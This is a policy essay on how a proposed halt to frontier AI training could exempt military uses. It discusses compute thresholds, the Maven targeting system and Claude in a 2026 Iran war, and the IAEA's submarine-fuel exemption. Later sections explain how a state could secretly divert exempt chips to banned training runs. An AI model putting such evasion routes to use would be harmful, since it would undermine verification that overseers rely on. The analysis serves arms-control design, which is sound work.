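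Narrow systems can do parts of cyber operations. A program that sorts files into harmful and harmless needs little computation and can do nothing else. But breaking into an unfamiliar network requires reading unfamiliar code and manuals, making a plan and changing it when it fails, and sometimes deceiving a person by email. Writing and debugging code also makes up much of AI research, so a military laboratory that trained a better cyber agent under the allowance could also advance the ability that the halt was meant to restrain.

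Multi-purpose robots create a similar pressure. A mine-clearing vehicle might manage with a recogniser and a simple controller. A robot that must also carry ammunition and evacuate the wounded in new places has to interpret unfamiliar objects and spoken orders. Developers of such robots often start from a model trained on images and language and teach it to produce motor commands.

Ukraine's experience suggests that armies want autonomous ground vehicles but do not yet have them. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and drones but no infantry. Soldiers steered the machines remotely, and CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation on the ground.

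Ukrainian developers also gain breadth without a general-purpose model by building separate modules for recognising targets and for navigating, then fitting them to many kinds of vehicle. Lockheed's air-combat agent had a similar structure, and Pope and colleagues note that developers could add more control networks to fill gaps in its skills. A dozen such modules might do much of what a general-purpose robot does, with no single training run near a threshold. However, this approach works best for jobs that engineers can break down in advance, and cyber operations are much harder to break down this way.

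### Specialised models near the thresholds

Epoch AI estimates the training computation of published models, and its data suggest that few specialised systems come close to the limits. In April 2024 Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, and only seven were trained without language or other text. A later snapshot, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, listed 221, of which 198 were language models. The rest included systems for generating images and video, modelling biological sequences and controlling robots. These counts exclude secret systems, such as any classified satellite model.

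Biology has the clearest exceptions. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the special reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reported that biology models whose computation is known used between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. The broadest models tend to be the largest. Epoch AI also found that the leading protein language models, which learn general patterns from sequences, use about ten times as much computation as specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape.

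| System | Training computation (FLOP) | Under the MIRI draft, as a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest YOLOv8 recogniser | 4.6 × 10^19 (calculated above) | No approval needed |
| Satellite model, one pass | 1.5 × 10^22 (hypothetical) | Approval needed |
| AlphaGo Zero | Above 10^23 | At least approval needed |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | Approval needed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Banned |

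Epoch AI judges that progress in biological AI depends more on data than on computation, and the same may be true of many military systems. A cap on computation would not remove the advantage of a ministry with years of battlefield footage that its rivals cannot buy. Developers can also save computation by adapting an existing model, as they did for about one in five of the 1,196 biology models in the 2026 database.

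Outsiders' estimates are too rough to enforce a treaty. Epoch AI labels some of its figures speculative, meaning the true value could be 30 times higher or lower. For an estimate of 10^23, that is a range from 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^24, which extends beyond both ends of the MIRI draft's approval zone. Inspectors could do much better, but they would need access to a laboratory's chips and records.

### Five ways to define narrow

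If negotiators defined a narrow system by the kind of data it learns from, the rule would misclassify some models. A model trained only on sonar recordings would count as narrow, but so would a language model trained only on text. A recogniser that combines video, radar and radio signals would count as general, although it does only one task.

A list of permitted tasks would be closer to how defence ministries describe their programmes. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard similarly describes today's drones as having "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. But a short description can cover a very broad job. "Find weaknesses in enemy software" is one task, so a list that included it would permit a cyber agent built on a frontier language model. Counting tasks is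 also arbitrary for simpler systems. The standard YOLOv8 models distinguish 80 types of object, which could count as one task or 80, and a drone with several modules could count as one system or several.

The type of output is easier to check. A rule based on it would allow narrow systems to produce labels, coordinates or control signals, but not text or computer code. It would exclude a speech transcriber, which produces text but can only transcribe. But a language model that reads intelligence reports and may answer only "hostile", "friendly" or "unknown" would qualify, even though its owner could lift the restriction with little or no further training.

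Testing for general abilities comes closest to what a halt is meant to control. Evaluators would give the model a wide range of problems and classify it as narrow if it failed most of them. However, a language model fresh from pre-training may answer badly until post-training brings out its abilities, so the test could wrongly classify it as narrow. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on DNA, would fail any written exam, yet Epoch AI classifies it as a general-purpose model. Whether it would be a mistake to classify Evo 2 as narrow depends on the purpose of the halt. Evo 2 is not a step towards a machine that can do AI research, but a government worried about engineered viruses would want to control it. As with a capability trigger, the result would come only after training.

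A compute limit alone draws the clearest line between narrow and general models, but it ignores what a model does. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would have stopped AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, while allowing GPT-2, OpenAI's early general text model, which Rahman and colleagues place below that level. Allowing general models under the limit becomes a more serious error each year as algorithms improve.

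Combining the rules would avoid many of these mistakes. If everything below a low compute limit were allowed, officials would not have to decide whether a drone's recogniser or a dogfighting agent was narrow. They would judge function only for the few larger projects, such as the satellite model, and could require each to have one declared purpose and evidence that no language model was used in training. Cyber agents would still be allowed, because their extra training uses little compute. Controlling them would require a separate limit on post-training existing general-purpose models, which a defence ministry would probably resist more than any other limit.

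### Why some technologies resist arms control

This line is hard to draw, which matters because states have rarely managed to control technologies whose uses are hard to tell apart. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes this to a conflict between detection and disclosure. A state needs enough information to catch a rival cheating, but inspections that provide it may also reveal military secrets.

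Two properties of a technology affect how severely inspection conflicts with military secrecy. The first is distinguishability, which Vaynman and Volpe define as the ease of telling military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers make it, how states deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need closer access. The second is integration, which is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When integration is high, an inspector who looks at one item can learn about many others.

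Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection strict enough to catch cheating would reveal more than states will accept. A technology falls into it when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is highly integrated into both the military and the civilian economy. Of the 24 weapons technologies they studied, they placed cyber weapons and modern drones in this zone. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

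Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence comes from technologies that changed over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because civilian and military rockets looked alike and the Soviets rejected inspections. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened silos and civilian rockets had become larger, so the two governments could agree on limits without inspections. Satellites, by contrast, took on more military and civilian roles, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from other military activities. According to Vaynman and Volpe, this is why states accepted intrusive inspections of civilian plants.

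Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian software look much the same and AI will spread through every part of the armed forces. They are extrapolating, since the 24 technologies they studied did not include AI or others that only enable or improve other weapons. They also treat AI as a single technology, while a halt that permitted some military use would treat frontier training and narrow systems differently.

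Enforcing the halt would be easier than telling military from civilian use, because a frontier run would be illegal whether a company or an army ordered it. Inspectors would only need to tell banned training from permitted training. If the ban is defined by size, this is fairly easy, because a frontier run needs thousands of chips and a drone's recognition model needs a few. If it is defined by function, inspection becomes harder, because inspectors could tell a satellite model from a language model only by examining the code and training data, which in a military laboratory contain secrets.

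The history of missiles suggests that states can make their activities easier to tell apart. A defence ministry could train its narrow systems on small clusters, separate from the hardware that runs its large models. Inspectors could then confirm the size of each cluster while learning little about the rest of the force. The ministry would have to buy more hardware and give up some flexibility, and the approach would not help with a satellite model that needed thousands of chips.

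For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession. They accept that other states could then respond only after a violation had done damage. This approach might suit the permitted narrow systems, where governments could agree on rules for how drones choose and attack targets. It would not work for the halt if MIRI is right, because there might be no one left to respond once someone had built an uncontrolled superintelligence.

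## General-purpose models in military use: Maven, Claude and the Pentagon

The United States already fights with software that combines narrow models with a general-purpose one. Its main targeting platform, Maven Smart System, uses vision models to find objects in images and a large language model to read documents and answer questions. A training halt that permitted military use of existing models would leave this software in service. Whether that would satisfy defence officials depends on how much they expect from models not yet trained. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 offers some evidence.

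### How Maven works

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the wider project, which includes the vision models, from Maven Smart System, the platform Palantir built for the people who plan and order strikes.

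The Maven platform puts drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a box, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

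In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir did not announce its partnership to put Claude, Anthropic's language model, on classified networks until November 2024, so most of the gain presumably came from the vision models and from putting the data in one place.

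A language model lets officers ask the system questions in ordinary English. It can summarise reports, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Palantir's tools also let users build their own assistants without writing code. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If this one official's estimates are right, the general-purpose model matters a great deal.

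### What officials have confirmed about the Iran war

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total above 13,000 by 6 April. Stanley publicly confirmed that forces had used Maven to conduct these strikes, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

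CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but the number of targets is a poor measure of what the software contributed. According to The Sentinel, Caine also said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against those particular targets. Hitting 1,000 targets also required weapons, which Defense One (2026) says included B-2 bombers and stealth fighters.

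A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that daily language-model use in Maven reached about 20 billion tokens at one point, and that peak daily use had risen by 4,425%. The earlier peak would therefore have been about 440 million tokens.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of the figure for training. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP to process 20 billion tokens, which 33 H100s could do in a day at full speed. The Pentagon probably needed many more, because Claude may be far larger and chips run well below full speed when serving users. But even a few thousand chips would be a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Stanley still said his biggest fear was that the department's computing capacity might not keep up with demand.

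### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. By July, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation, according to the Associated Press (2026). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

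The public therefore knows about the cause only through press reports, which mostly cite unnamed officials. One official said investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, and that the delay arose because the failures went back years, Egypt Independent reported. An intelligence analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. CNN's sources instead claimed that, for the sake of speed, officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

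Accounts differ on the part AI played. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, New York Times reporting from March carried by Oman Observer, describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. It adds that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause of the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that American analysts had compiled over decades. Later reports, which O'Connor cites, however, include over-reliance on AI among the causes.

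Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He also said that using Claude in targeting did not break Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. Washington says Beijing accepted that principle in November. If the model's developer could not find out what it did in a strike, a foreign inspector would be very unlikely to.

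If the accounts of old intelligence and an unseen note are correct, a more capable model working from the same records could have made the same mistake. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented it, and existing models can do both. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors if it copies current military practice. On that view, armed forces would gain more from checking the results of their strikes than from buying a newer model.

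### The order to field new models within 30 days

On 9 January, seven weeks before the war, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department could not work with models that were "months or years old". His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It ordered officials to arrange with AI companies for the latest models to reach forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models in future.

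The memorandum also set up seven projects with monthly progress reports. One would develop AI agents to help with work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another would give leading commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Hegseth wanted software built from interchangeable parts, so that a program could replace one component as soon as a better one came out. He accepted more risk in order to move faster, writing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what their makers intend.

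A halt would conflict with this strategy, though less directly than the 30-day rule suggests. The rule governs how soon forces receive a newly released model, so during a worldwide halt the Pentagon could obey it while using the same models for years. Hegseth's underlying aim was to stay ahead of other armed forces, and he expected military AI to remain a race for the foreseeable future. An ageing model would matter less if rivals also stopped training, but the memorandum does not discuss that possibility, so it is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to a halt that bound everyone.

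Putting a new model on classified networks in 30 days is also hard. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not easily switch on others, because integrating a model into these protected systems takes a lot of work. Maven's language functions had run on Claude alone, according to CSIS. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration said in a federal lawsuit that it used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, for strikes on Iran. Grok may have run outside Maven, which would reconcile the two accounts.

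### The dispute with Anthropic

Under the same memorandum, officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" into all AI service contracts. Anthropic's existing terms banned using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated their July 2025 contract, Anthropic refused to drop those limits. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *US AI arms race* (2026), the company had started with 25 pages of restrictions and reduced them to these two.

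The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required defense contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The military was relying on Claude in Iran at the time, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* described it as a tool the Pentagon could find difficult to give up.

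In mid-July the Air Force wrote to several of the largest defence contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from the software in weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later the Pentagon told the same companies they did not have to do so immediately, although the outcome of the litigation could change that again.

The reversal suggests that the Pentagon valued a model it already had, and that replacing one takes longer than the strategy assumed. But it is weak evidence of dependence on each new release. Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and exploiting software flaws, is better evidence. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, after the Pentagon had moved against the company, and the National Security Agency (NSA) tested it anyway. NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in military systems would be much harder without it.

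A halt would strengthen suppliers' position with governments by making each supplier harder to replace. At present a ministry that falls out with one company can wait for a competitor's next model, but during a halt it could choose only among existing models. The Pentagon has some protection, because OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide their models on classified networks. A smaller country that relied on one foreign company would have less. Its defence ministry might want a contract that gave it a copy of the model's parameters and the right to retrain the model without the company's consent.

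### How an existing model gets better

A ministry with its own copy could improve it in several ways without new pre-training. The cheapest is to fine-tune it on the ministry's own documents. Suppose an intelligence agency has a model with 70 billion parameters and an archive of one billion tokens, or about 7,500 books. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the archive takes:

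6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 ≈ 4 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Sixteen H100s at half speed would finish the training in about 15 hours. The model would learn the agency's vocabulary and the format of its reports, but probably not much about how to solve harder problems.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do that. DeepSeek showed how much difference this training makes when it released R1 in January 2025. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 started from the same pre-trained model, but DeepSeek gave R1 long training that rewarded correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek later said the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, or at most 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of that size could well exceed the MIRI draft's limit on training existing models, so negotiators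 could restrain the largest gains of this kind by keeping a separate post-training limit.

Smaller runs can help too, if a stronger model provides the examples. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff, then at Stanford University, and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and the reasoning that a Google model had produced for them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The model's score on the same contest rose from 27% to 50%, and reached 57% when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. The contest has only 30 questions, so the last gain amounts to two more correct answers, but it required no further training.

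Developers can also connect a model to tools, as the teams in DARPA's 2025 cyber contest did with older bug-finding programs. In a targeting system, one useful tool might search every intelligence database for notes on a site. Such a tool could have found the analyst's note about Minab, if the model had had access to the system that held it.

Running many copies of a model at once improves performance on work that can be split into parts. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one Claude model divided up a question and had other copies investigate the parts. On Anthropic's internal test, the system outperformed a single copy of the company's strongest model by 90%, while using about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. During a halt, companies could use their training chips to run more copies, provided the agreement left the chips in service.

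Reasoning longer or running extra copies of a model takes more computation each time, which matters for a force already short of it. These methods also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks and cannot look up. Nobody has measured how far a model from 2026 could improve over a decade without new pre-training, because companies have always replaced their models much sooner.

### What a freeze in late 2026 would leave in service

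A halt that took effect at the end of 2026 would leave Maven unchanged, with its vision models and whichever language models the Pentagon had cleared for classified work. It would also permit models that companies had finished pre-training but not released. Rivals would struggle to count these unreleased models, and a known starting date would encourage companies to complete as many large training runs as possible beforehand.

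Cyber operations provide the best public evidence of what armed forces would keep under a halt. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The NSA has tested Mythos on American military networks and used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. In August, tests were still under way of whether it could break into the best-protected foreign networks.

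If a halt had taken effect a year earlier, it would presumably have excluded Mythos. A few months' difference in the start date could therefore determine whether an armed force has such a tool for as long as the agreement lasts.

Other states and groups would also keep what they have. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked account that used Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" on American naval forces. IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) reports that the material included ship and aircraft identifiers and the names of American personnel, taken from captions on public photographs. The account's user had also researched weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals. It is unclear whether Iranian forces used any of this in an operation. Anthropic could cut off the account because it controls the servers Claude runs on, but no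 company could cut off someone running a downloaded model. Epoch AI estimated in October that such models were only six to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks.

### Whether armed forces would accept it

There is a good case that existing models would be enough for most military work. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael himself has said the department historically under-deployed AI. In April 2025, an American government audit found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework for its plan to connect sensors and commanders across the services. Maven is central to that plan. Finishing that work could bring years of improvement, and a halt to frontier training would not prevent it.

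The Iran war also suggests that faster targeting brings diminishing returns. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to O'Connor's sources. Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. A newer language model would probably have produced a longer list of targets without fixing that problem.

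Defence officials have reasons to reject this argument. They buy weapons for future wars, and the January 2026 memorandum treats the speed of adopting new models as decisive. Commanders who saw Maven's use rise sharply in one campaign may also expect later models to handle planning tasks that Claude could not. Palantir expects language models to play a larger part in planning operations, according to Albergotti's sources.

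The objection is strongest in cyber operations, where a tool's value depends on what the other side has. If both sides kept models like Mythos and used them to find and fix flaws in their own networks, each model would gradually find fewer flaws in the other side's systems. A state that secretly trained a stronger model could then find flaws that everyone else's frozen models had missed. The NSA would therefore have more reason to fear cheating than an army that uses AI to sort drone footage.

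The halt would also freeze the gap between American and Chinese models at its size when the halt began. In August 2026, American experts estimated that China was six months or less behind on the most advanced models. Chinese commanders might object to staying behind, and American commanders might object because they expected their lead to grow. Post-training would let China catch up somewhat, which would help reassure Beijing but worry Washington.

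A recently departed American official compared giving up Mythos altogether to "unilateral disarmament". The comparison fits a ban that binds only one country. Under a mutual halt, the United States would keep Mythos and give up only its successors, and its rivals would be bound in the same way, so the objection would be much weaker if the Pentagon believed that other states were complying. If it did not, permission to keep its existing models would do little to reassure it, because it would fear a rival's newer model.

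## Submarine reactor fuel: a military use exempted from nuclear inspection

Governments have already written a military exemption into one inspection regime. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China gives up nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. The treaty does not ban nuclear-powered submarines, although some of their reactors run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb. The IAEA's standard agreement therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than weapons.

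A training halt could permit military AI and still require inspection of the chips that run it. But a defence ministry that refused to admit inspectors would probably ask for an exemption like the one for submarine reactor fuel.

### What paragraph 14 requires

The Agency's Board approved the standard agreement in 1971. Its text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), is usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Safeguards, the Agency's word for its checks, are mainly bookkeeping. The state divides its nuclear sites into zones called material balance areas and records what enters and leaves each one. Inspectors take their own measurements and work out whether anything is missing:

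material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

A result much larger than the measurement error suggests that someone has removed uranium or plutonium.

Paragraph 14 suspends these checks. The state first tells the Agency about the planned military activity. It must make clear that the activity does not break any earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that the state will not make weapons from the material while safeguards are suspended.

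The state and the Agency then negotiate an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The Agency helps set the timing, procedures and reporting, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The exemption has no time limit and no cap on quantity. The state only has to keep the IAEA informed of the total amount and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports. A separate exemption for small quantities is much stricter, limiting a state to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total unless the IAEA's Board raises the figure. Highly enriched uranium counts toward that limit as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, so a state could exempt about 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, while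 one submarine can carry hundreds of times as much.

### Four navies and no finished arrangement

No state has completed an arrangement under paragraph 14. Canada might have been the first. Its government announced plans in 1987 to buy 10 to 12 nuclear-powered submarines but cancelled them in 1989. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026) compares the programmes that three other countries now have. Tariq Rauf is a former head of verification and security policy at the Agency.

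| Country | Planned fuel | Source of the fuel | Refuelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Uranium enriched to about 93% or more | United States and Britain | None in about 33 years |
| Brazil | Uranium enriched to less than 20% | Its own plants | Every 7 to 10 years, or sooner |
| South Korea | Uranium enriched to 20% or less | United States | Every 7 to 10 years, or sooner |

Brazil told the Agency in December 2021 that it wanted to start talks (IAEA, 2024). Brazil's safeguards agreement, shared with Argentina and the two countries' joint inspectorate, has its own version of paragraph 14 that provides for "special procedures". Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference in May that it had held regular consultations since 2022, and that senior officials from both inspectorates had visited its facilities. Rauf reports that these talks have made more early progress than Australia's. Brazil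 expects to launch the submarine in the 2030s.

In September 2021, Australia announced the AUKUS partnership with the United States and Britain, under which it plans to replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. The United States would supply three from the early 2030s, with an option on two more, and the rest would be built to a new British design.

Rauf estimates that each American Virginia-class submarine carries about 2,000 kg of highly enriched uranium. The Agency counts 25 kg as enough for one weapon, so each boat would hold enough for about 80. The real figure is secret, and other published estimates are nearer 500 kg, enough for about 20 weapons.

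Australia began formal consultations with the Agency in May 2023. The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026) reports that in June 2026 they were still discussing how to draw the material balance areas around the new naval sites. Inspectors had meanwhile visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. The latest public account is the British foreign ministry's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (FCDO, 2026). In it, a British diplomat speaking for all three partners on 10 September told the Board that it would receive the arrangement once Australia and the Agency's staff had agreed on it.

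China has repeatedly put the programme on the Board's agenda. The three partners object that this interferes with each state's right to negotiate safeguards in confidence. Their agreement, in force since January 2025, forbids any transfer of nuclear fuel to Australia before a safeguards arrangement is in place, so in practice the arrangement must be completed before the first American submarine is delivered.

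South Korea joined the list in October 2025, when President Trump approved its plans. In February 2026, Rauf found no sign that Seoul had formally notified the Agency. He adds that the Agency's head reported in 2004 that South Korea had carried out undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments.

### The objection and the replies

Rauf calls paragraph 14 a loophole. His main concern is that inspectors would lose "continuity of knowledge", their unbroken record of the material's location and condition. A submarine spends months at sea, where no inspector can check its reactor. When the fuel came ashore, the Agency would have to establish again what was there.

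The partners reply that Australia's fuel would be unusually hard to steal. It would arrive in complete, welded power units, according to *Combined Statements of the Australia, the US, and the UK on AUKUS* (2025), from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna. Opening a unit would be slow and highly visible, and would put the submarine out of action. The uranium would also need chemical processing before anyone could use it in a weapon, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or build plants for that processing. Inspectors could look for such plants across the country under the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that widens their access.

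These are good answers for Australia. They depend on the physical condition of the fuel and the absence of certain factories, and inspectors can check for such factories without learning much about the submarine.

An intact weld on the reactor would be better evidence that no uranium has been removed than a comparison of declared totals. Rauf wants inspectors to verify the amount and composition of the uranium before the supplier seals the reactor, mark the unit, check the seals at least once a year in port, and verify the unit again at the end of its life. Even then, inspectors would find it hard to account for all the uranium, because the amount a reactor uses up depends on how heavily the submarine has been used, which navies keep secret. On a 2,000 kg core, an error of 1.25% would equal 25 kg, enough for a weapon.

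Inspectors may not get all the access Rauf wants. He puts question marks against several of his proposals, including the annual check of seals. The AUKUS agreement requires the partners to keep naval reactor information from the IAEA, and the IAEA's access to American and British fuel plants depends on voluntary agreements. The partners say the arrangement "will not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight", but the public cannot judge that claim until it sees the terms.

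Rauf also objects that the exemption sets a precedent, and the partners answer this objection less well. PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021) reported that Rafael Grossi, the Agency's head, made a similar point within weeks of the AUKUS announcement. The partners first spoke of setting the highest non-proliferation standard, but after criticism from China and others they said they did not mean to impose a model on anyone else.

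Paragraph 14 is open to every state with a standard agreement, including those that make their own fuel. Iran told the Agency in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors. A government with enrichment plants could justify producing highly enriched uranium by citing a submarine programme, then keep the uranium out of inspection while it prepared the fuel.

The safety of the exemption depends heavily on which country uses it. Brazil's low-enriched fuel is much less useful for weapons than Australia's, but Brazil has the enrichment plants that Australia lacks, and its crews would open the reactor regularly to refuel. Rauf wants inspectors present at every refuelling to count the fuel elements by serial number. He also urges Brazil to adopt the Additional Protocol, which Brazil regards as voluntary.

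### Why exempt chips are harder to account for

Suppose a halt included a version of paragraph 14, and a defence ministry took 1,000 H100s out of inspection to run a targeting system. The ministry would declare the number of chips and promise not to use them for banned training. Years later it would return all 1,000, and the material balance would be zero.

Inspectors would learn almost nothing from the result. Bomb-makers have to take uranium out of a reactor, so a complete count of the uranium is some evidence that they have not. A training run, however, removes nothing from a chip, and it produces a file of model parameters that an officer could carry away on a portable drive.

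The ministry would also give up much less by cheating than a navy would. A navy that broke open a reactor would lose a submarine and then need a chemical plant to process the fuel. The ministry could load different software within hours, train for about 12 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training, and then return to targeting. It would lose only those 12 days of computing. An exemption lasting as long as an Australian reactor core would leave time for about 1,000 such runs.

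| | Submarine fuel | Chips in a military data centre |
|---|---|---|
| What a cheat needs | The uranium itself | Time on the hardware |
| Work needed to divert it | Cutting open a welded reactor, then chemical processing | Loading different software |
| Cost to the military | The loss of a submarine | A pause in service |
| What a full count on return shows | Probably no diversion | Nobody removed a chip |

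The risk of an exemption also depends on which country receives it. Australia can reassure inspectors because it has no enrichment or reprocessing plants. In a halt, the United States and China would most want an exemption, and both already have the researchers, code and data for frontier training. Their position would resemble Brazil's, except that the exempt chips could also be used for the forbidden training itself.

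The NPT also offers no precedent for exempting some military work of the strongest powers from rules that bind them. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states never had to put their naval fuel under safeguards, so paragraph 14 applies only to states that have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. A halt would have to bind the states with the most advanced AI while exempting some of their military work.

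### What could carry over to computing

Paragraph 14 is most useful to a defence ministry because it limits what inspectors may ask. The MIRI draft would have inspectors review the code and data for any run that needs approval. Under a procedure like paragraph 14, inspectors and the state would agree only on the dates, the location, the number of chips and the reporting schedule. A ministry could accept that more easily because it would not have to reveal what its models are built to detect. Rauf's template for South Korea puts the quantity and enrichment of the fuel in a sealed annex, and a state could declare its military chips in the same way.

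Such terms would be too weak unless the agreement also capped the number of exempt chips, and paragraph 14 sets no such cap on fuel. With a cap, rivals could calculate how long a secret run would take if a ministry misused every exempt chip. To guarantee a year's warning before a run reached 10^24 FLOP, a country could exempt only about 33 H100s in total. Maven would need at least that many for its busiest reported day. A ministry could not run a large intelligence service with so few chips, so most of its computing would still need some form of inspection.

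The cap would have to cover the whole country, as the one-kilogram exemption for nuclear material does. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents applies to each cluster, so a state could own many clusters just below it. Separate clusters train a single model less efficiently than one large cluster, but a determined government could try to link them.

Some chips, like the fuel in a welded reactor, would be harder to divert than others. An army would have to dismantle thousands of drones or missiles to build a useful cluster from the processors inside them, so negotiators could exempt these chips with little risk. Data centres would be more difficult. There, negotiators could ask for hardware that runs models well but trains them badly, such as small groups of chips without fast links between them. Inspectors would then check the wiring, which reveals less about the military's work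 than the software does.

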